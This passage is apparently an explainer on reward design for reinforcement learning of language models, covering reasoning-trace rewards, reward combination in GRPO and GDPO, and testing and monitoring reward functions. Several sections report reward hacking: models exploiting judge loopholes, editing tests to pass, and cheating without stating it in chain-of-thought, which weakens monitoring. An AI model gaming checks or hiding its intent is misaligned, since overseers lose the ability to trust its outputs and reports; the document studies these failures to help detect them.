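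The model did not need to reason on tasks with low scores. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly was about 5 points more accurate than one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate.

### Rewarding causal importance and sufficiency

The researchers next added each measure to the reward for correctness, with a weight of 1. To save time, they calculated CIR at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. Rewarding either measure raised it, and usually the other one too, without reducing final accuracy. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, though their wording became less varied. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks that the model could hardly do at the start.

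SR takes more resources than CIR because every rollout needs two calls to the verifier. Yu and colleagues didn't have the resources to repeat the SR runs with different random seeds, so they repeated only the CIR runs, which again matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

They were also worried that a model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace. The verifier would then have the question both times, so its two answers would match. To test for this, they scored the same traces with SR−, a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. SR− also rose, so copying the question doesn't explain the whole improvement.

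The sample traces in the paper's appendix suggest other problems. In one, the SR-trained model works through a hexadecimal (base-16) calculation. It gets the first step wrong, arrives at 0x45befea53, and then answers −0xa. The written steps have no visible connection to that answer, although a verifier could follow them to 0x45befea53 with or without the question. This is the gap in the formula described above.

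CIR has a different weakness, which is that the easiest way to earn its reward is to write down an arbitrary answer late in the trace and then repeat it. In one problem, the CIR-trained model had to find the smallest number of swaps that would make the digits of a binary string alternate. It filled two lists of about 20 entries with apparently arbitrary numbers and concluded that the answer was 557, which is impossible for such a short string. Nobody could predict 557 from the question, so the answer must depend heavily on the trace, and CIR rewards that dependence.

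In another trace, the same model counts the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It writes a binary number with eight ones but gives the count as 16, when the correct count is 17. Since 16 is much closer to 17 than to eight, the model may have estimated the count without using the digits it wrote. A few examples can't establish how common these faults are, but they show that higher CIR and SR don't guarantee sound steps.

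### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

An arbitrary answer like 557 earns nothing for its reasoning if the reward function scores reasoning only in correct outputs. Fan and colleagues use this form of gating with their trained grader in Posterior-GRPO, which they later renamed CG-GRPO. A valid format earns 1 point, and code that passes every test earns another. The reward function adds the grader's score for the trace, between 0 and 1, only when the output meets both conditions.

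Suppose four rollouts have valid formats, and the grader scores one trace 0.9 and the other three 0.3. The table shows each rollout's advantage when all four answers are wrong and when all four are right.

| Trace score | All wrong, no gate | All wrong, gate | All right, no gate | All right, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.73 | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 0.3 (three rollouts) | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

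When every answer in a group is wrong, training without the gate reinforces the one with the most polished reasoning. The gate prevents this. When every answer is right, the gate has no effect, and the grader's scores alone determine which trace training reinforces. Fan and colleagues present this as an advantage, because under ordinary GRPO the model learns nothing from such a group. It also makes the grader more influential as the model improves and more groups are entirely right.

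The gated reward worked well in the experiments. The table gives average accuracy on the coding benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, on a coding benchmark for a 4-billion-parameter model, and on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 30.7% | 24.5% |
| Tests or answers only | 54.9% | 32.5% | 48.0% |
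| With gated reasoning score | 58.5% | 36.1% | 51.5% |

The score rose gradually during training instead of jumping to 1.0, and outputs on one coding benchmark were 23.4% shorter than with ordinary training. A softer version, which multiplied the trace score by the share of tests passed, did worse than the strict gate. Replacing the grader with a general-purpose reward model also did worse, which is some evidence that the grader's judgments helped, and not just having any extra score among right answers. A run with random scores behind the same gate would be a better control.

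The gate therefore prevents a model from earning points for well-written reasoning when its answer is wrong. However, a right answer may still have little to do with the reasoning before it. The trace with the false triangle would pass the gate, and its score would then depend on a grader that ranks traces correctly less than two thirds of the time. Fan and colleagues found that programs with flawed reasoning sometimes passed the tests in their own data. They filtered these cases out of their benchmark, but the training reward has no such filter.

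A developer could put CIR behind the gate, so that a wrong answer earns no points for relying on the reasoning. This would remove the reward for inventing numbers like 557. The response with the false triangle could still earn the points, because a model can rely on bad reasoning and reach the right answer by luck.

### Whether to score traces at all

Some developers want to keep traces out of the reward altogether because they use them to monitor what a model is doing. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reports that a monitor that read a model's traces caught reward hacking in coding tasks much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. This works only if the model writes down what it intends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that leaves that intention out.

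If a grader deducts points for such a statement, the model can recover them by not cheating or by not mentioning it. The expense-claims model described earlier cheated without mentioning it, so its traces looked innocent and became useless as a warning. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, therefore recommend that automated graders not see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

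Keeping reasoning traces hidden from the reward function takes some care in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos model, which disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function.

The argument for scoring traces is that they can become less informative when they aren't scored. Under ordinary training, Lin and colleagues saw more contradictions, and Yu and colleagues saw many traces lose their influence on the answer. However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't appear to make models much harder to monitor. Both findings could be right, because the studies used very different models and measured different things. A small model may be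 able to solve a simple puzzle without its trace, while a frontier model probably needs its trace for a long task.

The risk also depends on what affects the reward. A developer can ask whether the score would change if the trace contained an admission of cheating.

| Reward | Effect of an admission on the score |
|---|---|
| Step markers, repetition, language | None |
| Process reward model, or judge with a rubric | Likely to lower it, if the grader treats the admission as bad reasoning |
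| Consistency check | Lowers it, if the trace endorses one answer and the model gives another |
| CIR or SR | No direct effect |

The effect of the consistency check is hard to interpret. In the legal tests, 285 of the 1,236 right answers from ordinary training came with a contradictory trace, compared with 42 of 1,192 after training with the full CLARITY method. Each contradiction had been a visible sign that the trace might not explain the answer. Since accuracy hardly changed, the model may have started to follow its reasoning or learned to write reasoning that fits the answers it would have given anyway. Measuring CIR before and after would help show which happened.

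If a model takes exams or writes code that people will test, better answers may justify less trustworthy traces. If people will rely on the traces to detect misconduct, the reward shouldn't include a judge's score of their content. CIR and SR are then more useful as measurements during training, because rewarding them gives the model an incentive to satisfy them in unintended ways.

Yu and colleagues also improved traces without scoring them. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to 0, they trained the model on a few worked examples from a stronger model before ordinary reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them, and SR ended at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose, which had not happened with either reward.

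## Combining several rewards into one score

Ordinary GRPO needs a single number for each rollout, so the developer has to combine the scores for correctness, tags, length and reasoning. The formula determines how outputs rank, but it gives much less control over how strongly each term affects training, because GRPO rescales the combined scores within every group.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

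The table compares five ways to combine a score for a right answer with a format score. It assumes that a right answer is worth 1 point and that the program can extract the answer even when the tags are wrong. Valid tags are worth 1 point in the first column of scores and 0.2 in the other sums.

| Output | Add, equal weights | Add, format worth 0.2 | Multiply | Pay for format only if right | Pay for correctness only if well-formed |
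|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well-formed | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Right, malformed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, well-formed | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, malformed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the two middle rows tie, as they did in the earlier four-rollout example. Lowering the format weight ranks the right answer above the wrong one. With more terms, every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one if the ranges of the auxiliary terms add up to less than the difference in correctness reward. For example, a format reward of 0 or 0.2 and a length term between −0.05 and +0.05 can change the total by at most 0.3, so a correctness reward of 1 is large enough.

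Multiplying the rewards gives both flawed outputs 0, which suits a task where neither is useful, but it makes the signal sparser. If a model is right 20% of the time and independently uses valid tags 20% of the time, only 4% of its rollouts get any reward, and 52% of groups of 16 contain no rewarded rollout, compared with about 3% when only correctness is scored. Multiplication can also reward lower quality when scores are negative. If a wrong answer gets −1 and its quality score is 0.5, the product is −0.5, so lowering the quality of a wrong answer raises its reward.

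Gating can run in either direction, and the two directions rank flawed outputs in opposite orders. Rewarding format only when the answer is right gives wrong answers no credit for being well formed. Rewarding correctness only when the format is valid scores a wrong, well-formed answer above a right, malformed one. That order makes sense if downstream software would discard the malformed answer anyway, but a developer can easily choose it by accident because "no tags, no points" sounds harmless.

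### Why a small weight may not stay small

In the earlier example of Kimi's group comparison, the four right answers have 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens and length scores of +0.5, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. If the length score has a weight of 0.1, their total rewards are 1.05, 1.017, 0.983 and 0.95. The standard deviation of these rewards is only about 0.037, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

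A weight of 0.01 or 10 would produce the same advantages. If every answer in the group has the same correctness score c, and the length score ℓᵢ has weight w, then:

Aᵢ = (c + wℓᵢ − c − w · mean(ℓ)) / (w · std(ℓ)) = (ℓᵢ − mean(ℓ)) / std(ℓ)

The weight cancels. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so an extremely small weight would still have some effect.)

If the 600- and 800-token answers are wrong, their length scores become 0 and −0.17, because Kimi's rule gives wrong answers no bonus for brevity.

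| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 400 tokens | 1.05 | +1.10 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, 600 tokens | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.017 | −1.01 |

The advantages of the two right answers differ by about 0.2. In the group where every answer was right, the advantages of answers with the same two lengths differed by 2.68, more than 13 times as much. Length pressure is therefore strongest on questions the model already solves. If the length term also applies to wrong answers, the pressure is just as strong on questions the model always fails.

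The developer may want shorter answers to easy questions, but the weight no longer controls how strongly training favors them. The length term also becomes more influential as the model improves, even though its weight stays the same. If every attempt is correct on 30% of the training questions, and the tags are always in place, then 30% of the groups train the model only on length, and that share grows as the model gets better.

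### Three ways to restore the weight

The easiest change is to make the length term give full marks to every answer within a budget. Four right answers below that budget then all score the same, and the group has no effect on the model. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a term of this kind for image and video captions, with full marks up to 2,048 tokens and a score that falls to 0 at 3,072. Above the budget the weight can still cancel, but there the developer at least wants shorter answers.

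Another option is not to divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. The four advantages in the all-correct group are then +0.05, +0.017, −0.017 and −0.05. The advantages of the correct 400-token and 1,000-token answers differ by 0.1 in both the all-correct group and the mixed group, so the weight has the same effect in each.

GDPO, from NVIDIA, keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately. For rollout i and rewards numbered k, with weights wₖ:

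Aᵢ = Σ wₖ · (rᵢₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

The algorithm then subtracts the mean of these values over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation. In the group where every answer is right, correctness doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing. The length scores become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 as before, but the weight of 0.1 now applies after the division.

| Right answer | GRPO | Without division | GDPO, before the batch step |
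|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | +1.34 | +0.05 | +0.134 |
| 600 tokens | +0.45 | +0.017 | +0.045 |
| 800 tokens | −0.45 | −0.017 | −0.045 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1.34 | −0.05 | −0.134 |

If the batch consisted of this group and the mixed one, the batch step would raise the largest value from 0.134 to about 0.19, still far below 1.34.

If a developer multiplies the length score by 0.1 inside the reward function, GDPO's normalisation cancels the weight in every group, including the mixed ones, so the weight has to go into the algorithm's own setting. Even there, it cancels if the model solves every question in a batch, because the batch step then divides by a spread that comes only from length.

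Normalizing each reward separately also magnifies the penalty for rare failures. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are right and 15 of 16 have valid tags, and the one malformed rollout is right. Its correctness advantage is +1, but its format advantage is −3.87 because a lone failure lies far from the group's mean. With equal weights, its total is −2.87, while the wrong, well-formed rollouts get −0.74. The format weight must be below about 0.48 for the malformed right answer to score higher than the wrong ones. When summing the raw rewards, any format weight below 1 is enough.

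### GDPO against GRPO

The NVIDIA researchers first compared the algorithms on tool calls, using ToolRL's training data and rewards. They trained each model five times for 100 steps and tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
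| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. *GDPO* attributes this to unstable training, but the scales of the rewards suggest a more specific reason. The score for tool calls had a range of 6 points, and the format score had a range of only 1. When every call in a group was equally good, the division would have raised a difference in format to full strength. Without it, that difference stayed small compared with the updates from other groups. The amplification that makes a length weight hard to control may be why the other models learned their tags, so anyone who removes the division should expect to set the weights again.

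For mathematics, the researchers trained three models on 40,000 competition problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and so did any output of at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer over-long outputs than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten, with one tie and four losses. The researchers' claim that GDPO consistently beat GRPO therefore holds for length but not for accuracy. GDPO's biggest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, where a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The same model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided the drop that occurred with GRPO.

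With both algorithms, the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dipped. The researchers then tried to protect accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long outputs on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model worse at keeping to the length limit.

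The weight cancelling out can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO preserves the weight and changing it still had almost as little effect. The researchers attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to stop early much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. Sanyal and colleagues had seen something similar when a fourfold weight did not make models learn the full tag structure first.

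Gating had a larger effect. In the gated runs, an output earned the length point only if its answer was also right.

| Training of the 7B model | AIME accuracy | Outputs over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any output | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length point only if right | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point for any output | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if right | 57.7% | 12.3% |

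Only the combination of GDPO and gating beat the untrained model. AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three points. On the other four benchmarks, gating changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points, and GRPO's by between −1.1 and 0. Gating also made the weight more useful, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long outputs.

A final experiment, on programming, shows that adding one reward can lower performance on another. The researchers rewarded the share of tests passed and a gated length score, then added a point for code that ran without errors. With GDPO, the extra point cut the rate of programs that produced errors on all four benchmarks, including from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. The share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. This is not surprising, because a program that runs but prints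 the wrong answer still earns the extra point.

Other groups have begun to use the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, trains a search agent with it, though using the method does not in itself test it against an alternative.

### Tuned weights and automatic ones

For comparison, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026, *When Rewards Disagree*) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, with rewards for format, the task and length. Many of the questions were about when an event happened. An answer to one of these counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true time spans was at least half of the total time they covered together.

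With groups of 16 and equal weights, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on seven of nine measures and tied on the other two, with somewhat shorter outputs. But GRPO with double weight on the task reward beat equally weighted GDPO on all nine, though its outputs were longer. Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO with the double weight, so combining the two changes might improve accuracy further.

They also varied the length weight. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing in GRPO, so only the two ratios among the three weights matter. The table gives results on one benchmark, averaged over three runs. GRAB is the researchers' own method.

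| Weights for format, task, length | Correct time spans | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| GRAB | 43.4% | 579 |

A moderate length weight shortened the output by a fifth without hurting accuracy, while a large one lowered accuracy by about five points. Li and colleagues describe the four fixed settings as varying a single ratio, but the run with equal weights also doubles the weight of format relative to the task, which may explain some of its lower accuracy.

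GRAB computes new weights for every group. It first drops any reward that doesn't vary within the group. It then finds the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that minimise the variance of the weighted sum of the standardised rewards. In practice, this favours rewards that tend to fall when the others rise. When all three rewards varied, the average weights were 0.15 for format, 0.39 for the task and 0.46 for length.

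The result is good because GRAB matched the best fixed weights with 38% fewer tokens. Its half-point lead in accuracy is small next to a spread of about 0.3 points between runs. GRAB's output length also falls between 468 and 846 tokens, a range that none of the fixed settings covered, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have come close.

The method can't take into account that the developer cares more about right answers than short ones, and it gave length the larger weight. It also doesn't solve the problem with the group in which every answer is right. If only length varies, length gets a weight of 1, and the final normalisation produces +1.34 again. Li and colleagues would probably accept this, because they argue that rollouts can safely be shortened when the group already agrees.

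### Simple rewards against complex ones

The best-known advice is to keep the reward simple. Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, appears to support this strongly. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 1,000 grade-school maths questions, five times with each of three rewards.

| Terms and weights | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.8, format 0.2 | 48.4% | 287 |
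| Accuracy 0.8, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05 | 22.8% | 412 |
| Accuracy 0.7, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05, step markers 0.1 | 29.9% | 385 |

Pradipta concludes that fewer reward terms work better and attributes this to conflicts between the terms. However, his length term rewards longer answers whether they are right or wrong. After weighting, a very short wrong answer loses 0.09 points, while one of 500 tokens or more loses 0.01. This difference is small compared with the 0.8 for accuracy, but when all six answers in a group are wrong and well-formed, their scores differ only in length and repetition, and the division scales those differences up to the same range as differences in accuracy. A model that is right a fifth of the time would fail all six attempts in about 26% of groups.

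This fits the results, in which three of the five four-term runs collapsed and Pradipta found that the models had learned to write long, empty answers. The thesis is therefore better evidence against an ungated length bonus than against having many terms, especially since the five-term reward did better than the four-term one. Pradipta didn't test the added terms one at a time, and results from one small model and one small set of questions can't support a general rule about complexity.

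Rewarding step markers increased their frequency from 64.9% of outputs to nearly all outputs, but did not improve results overall.

A much smaller experiment suggests the opposite. Rewarding format alone had earlier ruined a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy, but when the same experimenter weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, both improved over 100 steps. Valid formatting rose from 39.0% to 83.8%, and accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5%. Rewarding accuracy alone gave almost the same accuracy, 33.5%, but valid formatting fell to 6.2%.

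That suggests a second term can be added with little loss if it doesn't conflict with the first. But the experiment used one run per reward, 100 training questions and 50 test questions, and the gain in accuracy amounts to about three test questions. Neither this experiment nor the thesis is strong evidence for a decision about a larger model.

### Choosing, scheduling and dropping terms

No study has tested a complete procedure for building a combined reward, but the evidence supports a cautious order of work:

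1. Train briefly on correctness, plus any tags that the program needs to find the answer. Measure length, repetition and the rest without rewarding them.
2. Add a term only if those measurements reveal a problem. Write out a small table of outputs, like the one for adding and gating, and pick a formula that ranks them as intended.
3. Calculate the advantages for three imaginary groups, one all right, one all wrong and one mixed. If a minor term dominates one of them, gate it, give it a flat region or change the normalisation.
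4. Add one term at a time and vary one ratio at a time, keeping a separate record of each score.

The format reward should usually come first, because it makes the answers readable. The length reward can wait until accuracy has stopped rising quickly, since the NVIDIA runs show how fast a model can meet a length limit by sacrificing accuracy. Gradual changes to the reward weights also seem safer than sudden ones, judging by ToolRL's experiments with shifting weight from format to correctness.

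A program can also adjust the length weight from the measured length. Li and colleagues tested a rule of this sort as a baseline. With λ as the weight, L as the average output length in the batch and T as the target:

λ ← λ + 0.01 · (L − T) / T

The program keeps the weight λ between 0 and 5 and changes it slowly. For example, if outputs average 3,000 tokens and the target is 2,500, each step raises λ by 0.002. On the video benchmark, this run scored 40.2% with outputs averaging 556 tokens. It was nearly as accurate as GRPO with equal weights, and its outputs were a third shorter. GRAB was more accurate at a similar length. Under ordinary GRPO, a scheduled weight still cancels in groups where only length varies, so it mainly affects groups where other rewards vary too.

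A term is easiest to drop when its score no longer varies within groups, because it then has no effect on the advantages. A rule that takes little compute can still be worth keeping to prevent drift. Yang and colleagues, for example, started with a model that already wrote timestamps in the right format, and they included a format term only to keep it from drifting away from that format. A judge that requires an extra model call for every rollout is harder to justify once all its scores agree, and the developer can run it on occasional samples instead. Developers should also drop a term if it improves its own score without improving what it was meant to encourage, as happened with the step markers.

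### Combined graders in hosted services

Developers who use a hosted service write the scoring rules, and the company runs the training. OpenAI calls these rules graders. Each returns a score from 0 to 1, and a grader can be an exact text match, a measure of text similarity, a language model or a piece of Python code. A multigrader combines several of them into one score with a formula that the developer supplies. With `correct` and `brief` as two graders, a gated length bonus could look like this:

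```
0.9 * correct + 0.1 * correct * brief
```

A short right answer earns 1, a long right answer earns 0.9, and a wrong answer earns 0. OpenAI's *Graders*, the reference page for testing a grader before training, shows that the test result includes both the combined reward and the separate sub-rewards. A developer can therefore run the few outputs from step 2 through the formula and check how they rank.

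This service is closing. New users can no longer join the platform, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* documentation also allows one grader per job, which can be a multigrader. It lists OpenAI's o4-mini as generally available for this training and GPT-5 as a private preview. In April, Microsoft (2026) added three more grader models. Amazon has moved towards open-weight models instead. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced support for Qwen and GPT-OSS.

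A multigrader lets the developer add, multiply and gate rewards, but it outputs a single score, so the developer can't normalise each reward separately as GDPO does. The developer also doesn't write the training algorithm, and should assume that a reward with a small weight may still have a large effect on training. The flat length term is the most practical protection because it needs no support from the service. If `brief` returns 1 for every answer within the length budget, all correct answers that meet it earn the same score, so the algorithm has no difference to enlarge.

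## Testing a reward function and watching a training run

A combined reward can rank a few sample outputs correctly and still give points to text the developer never expected a model to write. Before training, the developer can look for such faults by scoring outputs designed to earn points they don't deserve. During training, logging each term separately helps show when the model has started to exploit one. After training, rescoring the outputs shows whether the answers improved or only became easier to read.

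### Outputs that should fail

Suppose the main test question is "What is 12 × 12?" and the model should reason before it answers. The developer writes a set of outputs by hand, most with one specific flaw, and decides in advance what each should score from 0 to 1.

| Output | Term to check | Expected score | Likely fault if the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty think block, then 144 | Format | 0 | The pattern accepts a block with nothing in it |
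| Answer tags quoted in the reasoning, with no answer block afterwards | Correctness, format | 0 | The program searches the whole output for tags |
| Two answer blocks, 144 and 154 | Correctness | 0 | The program accepts any match |
| Nonsense of the ideal length, then 150 | Length | 0 | The length reward isn't gated |
| The question repeated as reasoning, then 144 | Reasoning quality | 0 | The judge gives credit for relevant words |
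| A valid tool call with wrong arguments | Tool call | 0, or less than a correct call under partial credit | The program only checks that the call parses |
| A wrong answer under neat headings | Correctness, from an LLM judge | 0 | The judge responds to formatting |
| Ordinary working, then 144 | Every term | 1 | The program rejects good outputs |
| Ordinary working, then 144.0 | Correctness | 1 | The comparison is too literal |

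The last two rows matter because a broken program that always returns 0 would pass the other tests. The expected score for the empty think block depends on what the tags are for. If they only separate the answer from the rest of the text, a looser rule that accepts an empty block is fine.

The test itself takes a few lines:

```python
for name, text, term, expected in cases:
    score = reward_terms(text)[term]
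    assert abs(score - expected) < 0.01, f"{name}: {term} gave {score}"
```

Test outputs should go through the same chat template and software as real ones, since a template that supplies the opening tag can make an otherwise correct tag check fail every time.

Testing an LLM judge takes more than one example with neat headings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a method called Evaluator Stress Tests, which compares how much a judge's score moves when the formatting changes with how much it moves when the content gets worse. If headings raise the score more than a factual error lowers it, the judge isn't ready to be used in training. The method was designed for use during training, but a developer can run the same comparison beforehand on any set of saved answers.

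### Which loophole a model finds first

Some judges accept worthless answers as correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven judges with 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, accepted a lone opening brace on 69% of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 86%. xVerify, a much smaller judge, accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4% of them.

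A loophole only affects training if the model sometimes writes the text that triggers it. The researchers therefore predicted the first loophole from a measure they call exposure. With N as the number of outputs per training step, p as the share of outputs that contain the pattern, and FPR as the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it:

Exposure = N · p · FPR

Suppose a model writes 256 outputs per step, of which 2% are a lone brace and 0.5% are "Thought process:". At the acceptance rates above, the judge rewards the brace about 3.5 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.69) and the phrase about 1.1 times. The model should find the brace first, even though the judge accepts the phrase at a higher rate.

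In the main experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited a loophole in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In both runs that compared the brace with the phrase, the model exploited the brace first but had switched to the phrase by step 300. In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and the model exploited another each time. A developer who fixes a loophole should therefore repeat the test.

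Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. If a worthless answer is the only one of eight to earn a point, its advantage is +2.65. If seven of the eight earn a point, each has an advantage of only +0.38. A test on easy questions can therefore miss exploitation.

The researchers had to plant the patterns by adding them to the model's fine-tuning data. Before that, the model wrote them only 19 times in 174,760 outputs, and runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Sampling 4,000 outputs was enough to find every pattern the model could learn to exploit in these short runs, but in a longer run the model could find rarer ones.

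Fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning can accidentally teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic task and let them edit the tests that checked their answers. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 examples that passed the tests, 1.2% of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of problems. When they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the rate stayed near zero. All of the cheating examples had passed the tests, so worked examples need a stricter check than the reward itself.

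### What to log during training

The total reward can rise while the model gets worse at the task, so the developer needs to track each component of the reward separately. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, TRL records the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, the share of truncated outputs, and the share of samples whose group has no variation in reward. The documentation doesn't list separate lengths for right and wrong answers or the share of text inside the think block, so the developer has to add those metrics.

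| Signal | Warning sign | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each term | Stays at 0 | The check is broken, or the model never produces what it rewards | Print raw outputs, then fix the check or add examples |
| Mean of each term | An auxiliary term nears its maximum while correctness stalls | The model has found an easy way to earn it | Read the highest-scoring outputs, then gate or drop the term |
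| Spread within groups | Only a minor term varies, as when all answers are correct | That term alone directs training in those groups | Gate it or give it a flat region |
| Truncation rate | Rises | Repetition, garbled endings or a limit that is too low | Read truncated outputs before changing the limit |
| Length by correctness | Mainly wrong answers grow | The loss may divide by length | Check the loss and change the normalisation |
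| Length by correctness | Right answers shrink and accuracy falls | The length pressure is too strong | Lower the weight or allow more tokens |
| Share of text in the think block | Falls towards 0 | The model has stopped reasoning or moved it into the answer | Read outputs, and compare accuracy with and without reasoning |
| Share of text in the think block | Rises towards 100% | Outputs end before the answer | Check the closing tags and truncation rate |

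The standard deviation in a library's logs may not be the one that matters. Swift, another training library, calculates the spread of each reward function across all outputs and only the total's spread within groups. Suppose a length term gives 1 to all four outputs in one group and 0 to all four in another. The standard deviation across the eight is 0.5, but the term has no effect on training because it doesn't vary within either group. This function gives the right figure, which is 0:

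```python
from statistics import mean, pstdev

def spread_within_groups(scores, size):
    groups = [scores[i:i + size] for i in range(0, len(scores), size)]
    return mean(pstdev(group) for group in groups)
```

verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, documentation for training diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators), suggests a rule of thumb for the total reward. If more than half of the groups persistently show no spread, the reward has probably stopped distinguishing outputs, or the questions are too easy or too hard. The average spread within groups usually falls before that happens, so it gives an earlier warning.

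Length curves can also mislead if they average only finished outputs. Suppose three outputs have 2,000, 3,000 and 3,900 tokens, and the limit is 4,000. If the longest grows until the limit cuts it off, the average for finished outputs drops from 2,967 to 2,500, and the model seems to have become more concise. The rise in the truncation rate shows that it hasn't. The developer should also track the length of correct outputs on a fixed set of questions.

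None of these signals reliably detects a judge that accepts wrong answers, because the recorded correctness score then rises along with the reward. The developer also needs a score from a grader not used in training. Khalifa and colleagues could calculate the true score exactly because their task was arithmetic. For medical and scientific answers, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge throughout training. A widening gap between the two suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

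A short trial run may end before reward hacking starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. They counted hacking as starting once the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring outputs that used the shortcut had both passed a threshold. Six of their eight runs showed hacking, starting between steps 68 and 478, and a trial of 100 steps would have missed it in four of those six.

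### Separating format gains from accuracy gains

After training, the score on a benchmark may rise because the model gives better answers or because the program can find more of them. Here is an invented example:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 45% | 74% |
| Answers that the program can read | 60% | 98% |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 75% | 75.5% |

The strict score is the product of the other two rows. If accuracy among readable answers had stayed at 75%, the rise in the share of readable answers from 60% to 98% would alone have raised the strict score from 45% to 73.5%. That is 28.5 of the 29 points gained, so almost all of the gain seems to come from the tags.

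However, this calculation doesn't show what the unreadable outputs contained. The developer can find out by rescoring the saved outputs with a lenient answer extractor, a program that also accepts answers stated outside the tags. Suppose there were 100 questions, so 40 outputs were unreadable before training. The table shows two possibilities.

| Unreadable outputs that stated the right answer | Lenient score before | Lenient score after | Share of the strict gain due to format |
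|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 40 | 72% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 of 40 | 50% | 75% | 14% |

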